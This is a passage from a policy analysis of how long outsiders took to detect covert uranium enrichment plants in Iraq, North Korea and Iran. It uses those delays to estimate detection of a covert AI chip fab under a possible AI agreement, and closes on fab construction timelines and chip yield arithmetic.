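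The scientists tested their machines at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Construction of the first production plant began in about 1986 or 1987 at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq was also building a near-copy at Ash Sharqat, further north.

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year but saw only the buildings that Iraq had declared. The calutrons were in other buildings at the same centre. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, inspectors checked the declared reactor fuel and correctly found all of it in place, but this check did not cover Tarmiya.

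Western intelligence services suspected that Iraq wanted a bomb, and they followed its attempts to buy centrifuge parts. They did not expect a state to choose calutrons, which the United States had given up 45 years earlier. Export controls covered little calutron equipment for the same reason. At Tarmiya, buried cables carried the electricity from a substation some distance away, which hid one of the clearest signs of an enrichment plant.

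Tarmiya's buildings were large and visible from above, but foreign analysts did not recognise them as an enrichment plant. When the American-led air campaign began in January 1991, its planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than twenty such sites.

The programme was discovered after the war, when the ceasefire terms required Iraq to accept much more intrusive inspections. An Iraqi defector told American officials about the calutrons. On 28 June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the machines away from a military base near Fallujah, while Iraqi guards fired shots over their heads. Iraq admitted to the programme on 7 July. Detection thus came between 48 and 60 months after construction began at Tarmiya, and more than nine years after the programme began.

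In all that time, Iraq had made little more than a kilogram of enriched uranium by this method, most of it at levels suited to a reactor. Tarmiya was designed for 70 large separators, but only eight were running before the war, and they often broke down. Iraq hoped to make about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year at the plant, so even at full capacity a first significant quantity would have taken nearly two years. The embargo after the invasion of Kuwait cut off imported parts, and bombing then stopped production.

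Inspections caused none of these delays, since inspectors had not found the programme and their visits had not made Iraq slow it down. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, its engineers could have gone on installing separators in secret. The case has no lead time because Tarmiya never produced a significant quantity, and counting it as a plant that verifiers caught before it mattered would be a mistake. Terrible yields could similarly delay a covert fab and give verifiers more time, even if they had done nothing to slow it.

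Iraq also had a quicker route, using material that the inspectors knew about. After invading Kuwait, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel, planning to finish before the inspectors could respond. The war interrupted that work too. The United Nations learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan.

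### Yongbyon

North Korea's interest in enrichment was known by the time it built a plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) traces the first signs to purchases of vacuum equipment in the late 1980s. Foreign governments gave these signs little attention, partly because they thought North Korea couldn't enrich uranium. Pakistan later supplied about two dozen centrifuges. In 2002 and 2003 North Korea bought materials that could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 more.

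In talks with the United States in 2002, North Korean officials acknowledged an enrichment programme, but they denied it the following year. North Korea was therefore suspected of enrichment at least seven years before construction of the plant at Yongbyon. As with the early suspicions about Iran, the suspicion was about the country and did not lead to the discovery of a specific building.

Under a 2007 agreement, IAEA staff monitored the shutdown of several facilities at Yongbyon, including a plant that had made fuel rods. Their mandate did not cover enrichment. North Korea ordered them out in April 2009 and, by its own account, began converting part of the fuel-rod plant for enrichment that same month.

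Satellites photographed some of the work. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* describes a new hall, 120 metres long and 15 metres wide, with a bright blue roof. But an existing roof covered much of the construction, so the photographs could not show the layout inside. North Korea announced in June 2009 that it would start experimental enrichment, and in September that its experiments had succeeded, but it gave no location either time.

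In November 2010 North Korea invited a group from Stanford University, led by the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker, to see the hall. The visitors saw what their hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges with a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year. American officials later said they had long been following North Korea's enrichment work, but they have not shown that they had identified this hall. The building's location was already public knowledge, but no one had publicly identified it as an enrichment plant.

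The detection delay was 19 months, shorter than for most of the plants that outsiders found. Here too, the owner chose when to reveal the plant. If North Korea had waited another five years, the delay would have been much longer without any change in the skill of foreign intelligence.

The lead time depends on when the centrifuges began working properly and what they made. North Korea said they were for reactor fuel. 38 North judges that the hall could have begun enriching gradually in 2012 and produced at most about 47 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. At that rate, producing a first significant quantity takes about seven months. The lead time from the visit was about 27 months if production began in mid-2012, or about seven months if the plant was already making weapon-grade uranium in November 2010.

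Both figures may be for a plant that was not North Korea's first. According to Heinonen, experienced centrifuge developers expect to take four or five years to go from single machines to a plant with 1,000 or 2,000 of them. North Korea filled its hall with 2,000 in 19 months, so its engineers must have made and tested centrifuges somewhere else first. He concludes that there was an early research site, which nobody has publicly located, and possibly another enrichment plant. Judging by the dates of its purchases, North Korea could have had a demonstration plant as early as 2005.

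Even after the visit, outsiders could not measure what Yongbyon made. 38 North puts its total output of weapon-grade uranium by the end of 2020 at about 540 kg, with an upper limit of about 705 kg. The higher figure assumes that the first hall ran at full capacity for nine years and a second hall for six. If the plant made weapon-grade uranium at all, that is roughly 19 to 25 significant quantities.

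Analysts look for indirect signs of operation, such as melted snow above the places where uranium gas enters and leaves the machines. Stains near the cooling units show that the air conditioning has been on, but the operators would probably keep it on whether or not the plant was operating. At full capacity, the plant should have needed 300 to 400 transfers of uranium cylinders after 2012, but none appeared in the photographs that 38 North studied. The plant may have run well below capacity, or the satellites may have missed the transfers.

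### Kangson

The second North Korean plant stands outside Pyongyang, at a site analysts call Kangson. Satellite photographs suggest that construction began around 2002. In May 2018 the Institute for Science and International Security, which had identified Natanz from satellite photographs, named a suspected enrichment site without a confirmed location. In July the news magazine *The Diplomat* and researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California publicly identified the building.

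The public detection delay was therefore about 190 months, or nearly 16 years. Press reports said American intelligence had known of the site for years, so the private delay was shorter, perhaps by half or more. No released document gives the date when American intelligence learned of the site, and intelligence services may have been less certain of the building's purpose than officials later suggested to reporters.

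The building's purpose remained unclear after its location was published. In December 2020, Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, argued that the evidence pointed away from enrichment and that the site looked more like a workshop for centrifuge parts. Overhead photographs could support either interpretation, much as they had at Sihala in Pakistan four decades earlier.

The best evidence came from North Korea itself. In September 2024 its state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through a hall full of centrifuges, without giving the location. The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images and found them consistent with the main building at Kangson and a new annex. In March 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, told member states that enrichment was continuing at both Yongbyon and Kangson, as Kumar (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says N. Korea continues uranium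 enrichment, voices ‘serious concern’*.

Nobody outside North Korea can say when Kangson made its first significant quantity, or whether it made uranium for weapons or supplied partly enriched uranium to another site. If it was running by the mid-2000s, it could have produced enough for a bomb more than ten years before it was publicly exposed. Of the five plants, it is the most likely to have a negative lead time, at least for verifiers without access to secret intelligence.

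### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors have lost track of a programme they once measured closely. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants, including Natanz and Fordow. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, but by the end of June the agency had withdrawn them all.

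Inspectors regained only partial access. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement that November. Inspectors reached almost all the undamaged facilities at least once before late February 2026, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and inspections stopped. Since then, inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September.

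The IAEA knows fairly well how much enriched uranium Iran had on the day the first attacks began. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026) puts the total at 9,875 kg. Most of it was low-enriched, but 440.9 kg was enriched to as much as 60 percent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. By the IAEA's measure, the 440.9 kg is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further.

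In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency could not verify the location or condition of this 60 percent enriched uranium, or of another 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Grossi wrote that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026) notes that under the agency's guidelines, inspectors should check such highly enriched material every month. By the November report, they had not done so for 17 months.

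Satellites fill a small part of the gap. Before the strikes, Iran kept some of its 20 and 60 percent uranium in tunnels at Isfahan, and in early 2026 the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around an entrance. The vehicles could have been moving uranium or clearing rubble. *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*, a February 2026 Reuters report carried by Dawn, says that the agency and Western governments believed most of the 60 percent material had survived. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged plants, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That is useful evidence about the known sites but much weaker evidence about places the agency has never seen.

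One such place is an enrichment plant that Iran declared to the agency on 12 June 2025, the day the agency's governing board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented them. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, which the Americans bombed. Iran says the plant was attacked but has not let inspectors check.

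Iran may also have undeclared sites. The IAEA has had no access to the workshops that make centrifuges since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. That same month, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and places, and again stopped following the rule that it report new plants early. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, but it has not reported finding a new secret enrichment plant.

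A secret plant could now be very small if it started with uranium already enriched to 60 percent. By the standard formula, producing one significant quantity at 90 percent from that material takes about 60 SWU, assuming the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235, against about 5,400 SWU from natural uranium. In principle, 200 centrifuges of the kind at Yongbyon could do the 60 SWU in four weeks, in about a tenth of the space of the first hall there. Real operators would need longer, and they would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a weapon. But outsiders had years to notice large construction projects at Natanz and Fordow, so those cases are a poor guide to finding a room of that size.

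Iran has made the return of inspectors conditional on a permanent end to the war. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's legal authority as cover for their attacks. The attacks on Iran's known plants have left inspectors knowing less about its uranium and centrifuges than they did before. The United States has since offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

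The same could happen under an AI agreement. If a crisis ended inspections, verifiers might lose track of chips they had already counted, and a violator with a hidden stock of chips would need far fewer chips from a covert fab.

### The five late or misjudged cases compared

All delays and lead times are in months. The purpose and exposure dates for Kangson are public dates, and American intelligence probably identified the site earlier. Yongbyon's lead time is estimated from 38 North's capacity figures.

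| | Lanzhou | Pilcaniyeu | Tarmiya | Yongbyon | Kangson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of construction | 1958 | 1978 | 1986 or 1987 | April 2009 (conversion) | About 2002 |
| First foreign suspicion | By April 1962 | None known | 1980s, of a national programme | By 2002, of a national programme | By 2002, of a national programme |
| Site located | Photographed September 1959 | November 1983 | Visible but not recognised | Already known as a fuel-rod plant | July 2018 |
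| Purpose identified | By July 1963 | November 1983 | June–July 1991 | November 2010 | Claimed in 2018; disputed until 2024 |
| Public exposure | No clear date | November 1983 | July 1991 | November 2010 | May–July 2018 |
| First significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium | About October 1964 (first test) | None | None | 2011–13, if used for weapons | Unknown |
| Source of discovery | Aerial photographs | Owner's announcement | Defector and post-war inspections | Owner's invitation | Research groups, press and satellite photographs |
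| Step that failed | Estimate of progress | Suspicion | Purpose | Purpose | Location, then purpose |
| Delay to identified purpose | 61 | 65 | 48–60 | 19 | About 190 to the first public claim |
| Delay to public exposure | Unknown | 65 | 48–60 | 19 | About 190 |
| Lead time from identified purpose | 15 | No end point | No end point | 7–27 | Unknown, possibly negative |

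## What the nuclear record shows when the cases are counted together

Outsiders took between 17 months and nearly 16 years to identify the nine enrichment projects described so far. A larger set of plants might give firmer figures. The most promising one is the Nuclear Latency Dataset, which *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) introduced. It lists plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium that states built between 1939 and 2012. The first version had 241 plants in 31 countries, and version 1.2 has 253. The catalogue entry *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016) describes all 253 as capable of enrichment, but some only extract plutonium.

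### A dataset without discovery dates

For each plant, the dataset gives the country, technology, size, and start and end years of construction and operation. The documentation page *nl_1.2_df* lists further columns for military purpose, foreign help and international inspections. Another column marks covert plants, which, according to open sources, a state began to build without the international community's knowledge. Of the 31 countries in the first version, 21 built at least one covert plant.

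The dataset has no discovery dates, so we cannot use it to calculate detection delays. It has no output figures either, so we cannot use it to calculate lead times. A researcher could add discovery dates, but even the construction dates are uncertain. In the dataset, Argentina started building Pilcaniyeu in 1979, a year later than the date used above, which would cut the detection delay from 65 months to 53. The dataset also lists the plant as operating only from 1987, more than three years after Argentina announced that it had learned to enrich uranium.

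Fuhrmann and Tkach searched for plants only in the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and they required two independent sources for each plant. They acknowledge that some secret plants may be missing, but think the press has been fairly good at uncovering them. That is hard to check, because nobody can count the plants that were never uncovered.

### Scores for forecasts

Other researchers have measured how well intelligence agencies forecast nuclear programmes. According to *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on the American record, analysts overestimated some states' progress and underestimated others'. In *Weapons grade*, Koch reports that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo sees a decades-old pattern of overestimates and considers them dangerous because they can lead to rash decisions. The online appendix for *Learning to Predict Proliferation*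 scores American assessments country by country and tests possible reasons why they improved.

*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina between the 1960s and the 1980s. It finds that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate, except where they expected an arms race, and that more information about a state's intentions did not necessarily make their assessments more accurate. In 1969, for example, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee told policymakers that it could give six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, and longer for a full-scale test underground, but that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. Policymakers did not get six months' warning before India set off its first device in May 1974.

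*Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, like similar studies, scores judgements about countries, such as whether India would build a bomb. It uses only full assessments written for senior decision-makers, so it leaves out most routine reports, including the kind in which an analyst might first mention an odd building. Its results help show whether analysts would correctly judge a programme's purpose and progress, which they failed to do at Lanzhou, but not how soon anyone would find a plant.

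### The median delay

The table below gives detection delays in months for the remaining nine cases, at two grades of detection. It uses 54 months for Tarmiya, the middle of its range. It counts Fordow from 2006, when work at the site resumed, except in the last column, which counts it from 2002, the date that Iran's nuclear archive supports.

| Grade of detection | Cases | Shortest delay | Longest delay | Median | Median with Fordow from 2002 |
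|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose identified | 9 | 17 | About 190 | 38 | 54 |
| Public exposure | 8 (no date for Lanzhou) | 13 | About 190 | 38.5 | 46 |

The two medians are almost equal, but this does not mean that governments immediately publish what they find. Both grades have the same date for Libya, Pilcaniyeu, Tarmiya, Yongbyon and Kangson, usually because nobody has released evidence of an earlier private discovery. Only Kahuta, Natanz and Fordow allow a comparison. At Natanz, the exiles named the site four months before anyone publicly identified its purpose.

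Changing the start date for a single plant moves the first median by 16 months, so nine cases are too few to give a precise estimate. The range from the second-shortest delay to the second-longest, 19 to 65 months, would contain the true median about 96 percent of the time if the cases were independent and randomly sampled, but they are neither. Iran and North Korea account for four of the nine, and six drew on technology from Khan's network, so an intelligence service that penetrated the network had a head start on finding several plants at once.

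Chance also played a large part in some discoveries. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) judges that an informant is the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons or bomb material, and that satellites would probably miss one. An enrichment plant is easier to see, but people with inside knowledge still mattered. An exile group identified the site at Natanz, and a defector described Iraq's calutrons. Verifiers can encourage such people to come forward, but cannot predict when they will.

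### Plants missing from the count

The nine cases include no plant that is still secret. Heinonen suspects that North Korea had an early demonstration plant. If it did, its detection delay is already more than 20 years.

Such a plant would raise the median even if we do not know its exact delay. The nine delays to identified purpose are 17, 19, 30, 30, 38, 54, 61, 65 and 190 months, so the median is 38. Adding one plant with a very long delay raises the median to 46 months, halfway between 38 and 54, and adding two raises it to 54. If two such plants existed undiscovered, verifiers who planned around 38 months would be relying on a figure 16 months too low.

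This bias is worst for recent construction. The four plants begun before 1990 have a median delay of about 58 months, while the five begun since 2000 have a median of 30. Detection may have improved, but outsiders have had more than 60 years to learn about a plant begun in 1958, and a plant begun in 2015 that is still hidden cannot appear in the list.

Four of the recorded delays are also minimums, because they ended without a successful search. The delays ended when Argentina, Libya and North Korea opened their sites and when Iraq lost a war.

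Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends. The Kaplan-Meier method, their usual solution, counts each patient up to the day of leaving and then removes that patient from the calculation. We can treat the four projects in the same way:

- At 17 months, outsiders identify Natanz, one of nine plants, so 8/9 are still hidden.
- At 19 months, Yongbyon leaves the calculation and seven plants remain.
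- At 30 months, outsiders identify Kahuta and Fordow. The share still hidden falls to 8/9 × 5/7, or 63 percent.
- Libya leaves at 38 months and Tarmiya at 54, so only three plants remain.
- At 61 months, outsiders identify Lanzhou. The share falls to 63 percent × 2/3, or 42 percent.

This method gives a median of 61 months, when the share still hidden first drops below half, compared with 38 months by simple counting. It assumes that outsiders would have been as likely to find the four projects as the others. That is generous to outsiders in Argentina's case, since no foreign government is known to have suspected the plant.

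Counting secret intelligence would instead shorten the delays. Halving Kangson's delay to 95 months, to allow for what American intelligence reportedly knew before 2018, would leave the simple median at 38 months, because 95 is still in the longer half of the list. But if declassified files showed that someone had identified Pilcaniyeu or Tarmiya within two years, the median would fall to 30 months.

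The record contains even fewer lead times than delays. Only Kahuta, Lanzhou and, if it made weapon-grade uranium, Yongbyon have a lead time that ends in actual output for weapons. When a plant was abandoned, we can tell how long outsiders took to find it, but not whether they would have found it in time had its owner carried on.

### The inspectors' record

Baker's review of how often verification systems have failed is more encouraging. The IAEA's older system, which checks declared nuclear material, repeatedly missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Its negotiators did not design it to find them, partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to do so. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol since the late 1990s, and this stronger system has had no known major failure.

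That finding is weak evidence, because the stronger system is what Baker calls "nearly untested". Baker knows of no state that tried to build a secret enrichment or plutonium plant while the protocol was in force there. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under the protocol. Inspectors established that Iran had carried out undeclared nuclear activities, but it is unclear how long afterwards they did so.

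Catching every known secret plant is strong evidence that a detection system works only if there were many plants to catch. A system that catches half of all secret plants would have a one-in-eight chance of catching the first three. The IAEA's standard for noticing the theft of the most sensitive material from declared sites is a 90 percent chance of detection. To be 95 percent confident that a system was at least that good at finding secret plants, we would need to see it catch 29 in a row, since 0.9^29 is just under 5 percent.

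The lack of attempts may mean that the protocol deters states from cheating. But a state that wants nuclear weapons is also less likely to sign such an agreement, as *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* points out, and a state can stop applying the protocol, as Iran did in 2021. The record does not show whether deterrence or self-selection explains the lack of attempts. An AI agreement could likewise have a clean record because the states most likely to cheat had stayed out.

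Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and none of these investigations began mainly with the agency's routine work. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for the investigation. In Iraq, the IAEA was using special powers that the UN Security Council had granted after the Gulf War. National intelligence services therefore deserve most of the credit for the agency's successes, and an AI inspectorate without such tips could not expect the same results.

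The claim of "no known major failure" also depends on what counts as a failure. Baker uses the phrase for the strongest treaties between the United States and Russia, including the INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. The United States accused Russia of cheating about five years after Russia began developing a banned missile. Baker tentatively considers the monitoring adequate, since Russia seems to have finished testing the missile about two years after the accusation and had deployed fewer than 100 of them three years after that. But outsiders identified most of the nine enrichment projects in less than five years.

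Baker gives two reasons to think few nuclear secrets remain undiscovered. A state that has built a bomb usually wants others to know, for deterrence or prestige, and new leaders often expose what their predecessors hid. Both reasons apply more strongly to bombs than to the plants that make material for them. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 but did not show its enrichment hall to any outsider until 2010.

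### From detection to action

The United States had identified the purpose of Iran's Fordow plant by January 2009, and inspectors reached the site that October. The UN Security Council imposed new sanctions on Iran in June 2010, at least 17 months after the United States identified the plant's purpose.

Subtracting those 17 months from Fordow's lead time of 24 months leaves seven months of usable warning. On the less favourable estimate of 18 months, it leaves one. Even that depends on counting the sanctions as an adequate response, although Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow 18 months after they were imposed.

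In the Syrian case, the attack came before the IAEA's investigation. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert that it had identified as a secret reactor for making plutonium. American officials publicly agreed seven months later. According to Baker, Western intelligence agencies told the IAEA about the reactor only after the attack. The IAEA never used its power to demand a special inspection. In May 2011, 44 months after the bombing, it concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

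Israel could act early because it trusted its own evidence and did not wait for anyone to confirm it. A group of states that waited for an international finding might have waited longer than the median time it took to discover an enrichment plant. Such findings take time because the accused state controls the site and can refuse access or clear away the evidence, as Syria did. If an AI agreement let states respond only after a formal finding, a comfortable lead time could therefore run out before they were allowed to act.

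### Whether past rates still hold

The newest of the nine plants dates from 2009, and the technology for both hiding and finding such plants has changed since. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help states hide weapons programmes and technologies that help others find them. Those that help with hiding include 3D printing of centrifuge rotors and AI models that can stand in for scarce experts. Both would reduce the need for the kind of foreign purchases that exposed Kahuta and the Libyan project. Those that help with detection include daily commercial satellite images, heat sensors in orbit and software that looks for suspicious patterns in trade.

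Allison and Herzog expect hiding to improve smoothly and fast at first, because companies develop the underlying technologies for other customers. They expect detection to improve in occasional jumps, because governments tend to fund it after a crisis, as they did when the discovery of Iraq's programme led to the Additional Protocol.

The model gives hiding a score of 20 at the start and detection a score of 50. If G is the hiding score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting an attempt is

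0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4G))

so it never falls below 10 percent. States make one secret attempt every 20 years on average. In one variant, they try up to four times as often once hiding is far ahead. In another, governments make three large investments in detection within six years, in place of two modest ones, and each point of advantage then counts for more. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

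| Doubling time of hiding technologies | Modest detection upgrades | Modest upgrades, more attempts | Large investments | Large investments, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 16% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 32% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog present the scores as a way to structure analysis and warn that they are not predictions. The results depend heavily on guesses about behaviour. For example, varying how strongly states respond to an advantage in hiding more than doubles the expected number of undetected attempts. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their own formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

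The starting point is also much too favourable to verifiers. With scores of 20 and 50, the formula gives an almost 100 percent chance of detection, which is hard to reconcile with Pilcaniyeu or Tarmiya. Allison and Herzog chose the slope of the curve to match the IAEA's 90 percent standard, but that standard is a target for material at declared sites, not a measure of how often secret plants are found. They checked their rate of attempts against four secret programmes that came to light after 1990, so their figures also leave out any undiscovered programme.

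The model also treats each attempt as either detected or not, without including how long detection takes, so it cannot be used to update the 38-month median. It does give a reason to expect that median to rise if states need fewer foreign purchases, and perhaps to fall if daily satellite images reveal construction sooner.

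## How long a new fab takes to reach useful yield at volume

By simple counting, outsiders took a median of 38 months to identify the purpose of a secret enrichment project. With the same delay, some secret fabs would be found before they could make AI chips in quantity and others after. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. In April 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and one to two more to ramp up production, with "no shortcuts", according to the industry site SemiWiki. That is 36 to 60 months in total. Wei was talking about Elon Musk's plans for his own fab, so he had a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, but records of recent projects mostly support his figures.

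### The stages of a fab project

Before construction starts, a company has to choose a site, design the fab and get permits. In the United States, permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large fab, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. Time to meaningful output starts at groundbreaking, so it excludes this stage. A government building a fab for itself could probably shorten the stage.

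Builders then put up the shell, the structure that holds the equipment. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the shell at 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost of a fab on a new site. Builders then fit out the cleanroom inside the shell, where filters keep dust away from the wafers. According to 3DTested, chipmakers check that the cleanroom's temperature, pressure and humidity are stable before they move in production tools.

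A leading-edge fab needs many tools. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, has to install and calibrate more than 200, according to Tom's Hardware. Most take hours or days each to set up, but lithography machines take much longer. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and come only from the Dutch company ASML. Shipping one takes 40 freight containers. Rapidus received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and made the first exposure with it on 1 April 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*.

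Engineers then have to qualify the process, which means showing that the full sequence of steps reliably makes working circuits. Qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year after the tools are installed, according to EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*, and longer for the most advanced chips, which need more than 1,000 steps. A wafer typically spends about three months in the line, so engineers who change an early step to fix a fault may wait most of that time to see the full effect.

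Some of this work can overlap. A company can order lithography machines before the shell is up, and install tools in one part of the cleanroom while builders finish another. It can also develop the process elsewhere. Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to an IBM research centre in New York State in 2023 and 2024, while builders worked on its fab in Hokkaido. But engineers cannot test the complete process until they have at least one working tool of every kind, so one missing machine can delay all the later work.

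The durations below are rough, and come mainly from the projects described later in this section.

| Stage | Typical duration | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | 12–18 months for US permits, before groundbreaking | Tool orders, process development elsewhere |
| Shell and cleanroom | 15–24 months | Tool orders, process development elsewhere |
| Installation of a first complete line | 3–12 months | Work on other parts of the cleanroom |
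| Process qualification and first wafers | 6–12 months | Installation of more tools |
| Yield improvement and rising volume | 12–24 months, longer for an unproven process | Each other, and sales of the first chips |

### Why yield is harder for AI chips

A fab that processes thousands of wafers a month may still produce very few AI chips, because AI chips are unusually large. The simplest yield formula shows why:

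Y = exp(−A × D)

A chip with an area of A square centimetres has A × D fatal defects on average, where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random and independently of one another, the number on a chip follows a Poisson distribution, so the yield is Y = exp(−A × D), the chance that a chip has no fatal defects.

The main chip in an Nvidia H100 covers 8.14 cm². At 0.1 defects per cm², it has 0.814 defects on average, and the yield is exp(−0.814), or about 44 percent. At 0.5 defects per cm², the average is 4.07 and the yield is under 2 percent. A wafer with room for 60 such chips would give 26 or 27 good ones in the first case and one in the second.

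| Defects per cm² | Yield, 8.14 cm² chip | Yield, 4.07 cm² chip | Yield, 1 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 67% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 44% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 29% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 13% | 61% |

Phone processors are roughly the size in the last column. At 0.5 defects per cm², a fab could sell phone chips at a tolerable yield while throwing away nearly every large AI chip. News that a new fab has begun volume production is therefore weak evidence that it can make AI chips.

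Designers can reduce the problem by splitting one large chip into two smaller ones. At 0.5 defects per cm², only 13 percent of the halves work, but the fab can test them and pair up the good ones. It gets nearly eight times as many complete processors from each wafer as it would with the undivided chip. The pairs need more complicated packaging and lose some performance in the connection between the halves.

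The formula is also somewhat too pessimistic, because real defects tend to cluster, and ten defects on one chip ruin fewer chips than ten spread across ten chips. A common correction replaces the formula with (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the yield of the 8.14 cm² chip is 51 percent at 0.1 defects per cm² and 11 percent at 0.5. Nvidia also designs its chips with spare processing blocks. The H100 has 144 blocks and its main version uses 132, so a chip with a few bad blocks can still be sold.

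In another respect, the formula is too optimistic because it counts only random defects. A process step that is wrong across the whole wafer can make every chip fail, however clean the room is. Engineers in a new fab usually have to fix such faults before random defects become their main problem.

The time needed to improve yield depends on how quickly defect density (D) falls. Cutting D from 0.5 to 0.1 takes about 2.3 halvings, which would take 14 months if a team halved D every six months, or 28 months if it halved D every year.

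### Construction times by country

The largest set of measurements comes from VerWey, who used an industry database to study 635 fabs on new sites. All started construction in 1990 or later and began production by the end of 2020. The average time from the start of construction to the start of production was 682 days, or about 22 months.

| Region | Average time to production (days) | Months |
|---|---|---|
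| Japan | 584 | 19 |
| South Korea | 620 | 20 |
| Taiwan | 654 | 21 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 | 23 |
| China | 701 | 23 |
| Americas | 736 | 24 |
| South-east Asia | 781 | 26 |

Regional differences are small compared with the five or more years that some projects take. In the United States, the average build time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while in China it fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. China built 95 new fabs in the 2010s, and the United States built 22. The engineering company Exyte found a wider gap between Taiwan, where building a fab takes 19 months, and the United States, where it takes 38. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes this gap to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock.

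VerWey's average is a poor estimate for a covert AI chip fab, and most of its flaws make it too short. It only covers the time to the start of production, when yield and volume may both be low. It includes fabs for simple chips as well as advanced ones. It leaves out projects that never produced anything, and includes fabs started in the late 2010s only if they were quick enough to begin production by December 2020. The Chinese figure has a further problem, because foreign companies such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC owned most of the large advanced fabs there. They brought their own processes and experience, and could buy the best foreign tools.

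A leading company can be quicker than the average. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (October 2026) reported that TSMC planned a new fab in southern Taiwan that would start production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later. TSMC already runs a large cluster of fabs in Tainan, with trained staff and suppliers nearby, and may have started preparing the site before the announcement.

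### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC's first advanced fab in the United States is a better test of how an experienced company does on an unfamiliar site. Construction near Phoenix was under way by 1 June 2021, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC starts construction of 5nm chip plant in Arizona* (2021). *TSMC Unveils Major U.S. Fab Expansion Plans* (Shilov, 2022) reported that the company finished the building in 2022 and began installing tools that December. Getting from the start of construction to tool installation took about 18 months, close to the usual pace in Taiwan.

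TSMC then could not find enough skilled people to install the most advanced equipment, and workers complained about safety and management. The company moved its target for full production from 2024 to 2025, according to Fortune (2024). But in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that high-volume production had begun in the last quarter of 2024, 40 to 43 months after June 2021. NIST, the American agency that publishes a summary of the government's subsidy for the project, expected production to start in the first half of 2025, which would be 43 to 49 months after June 2021.

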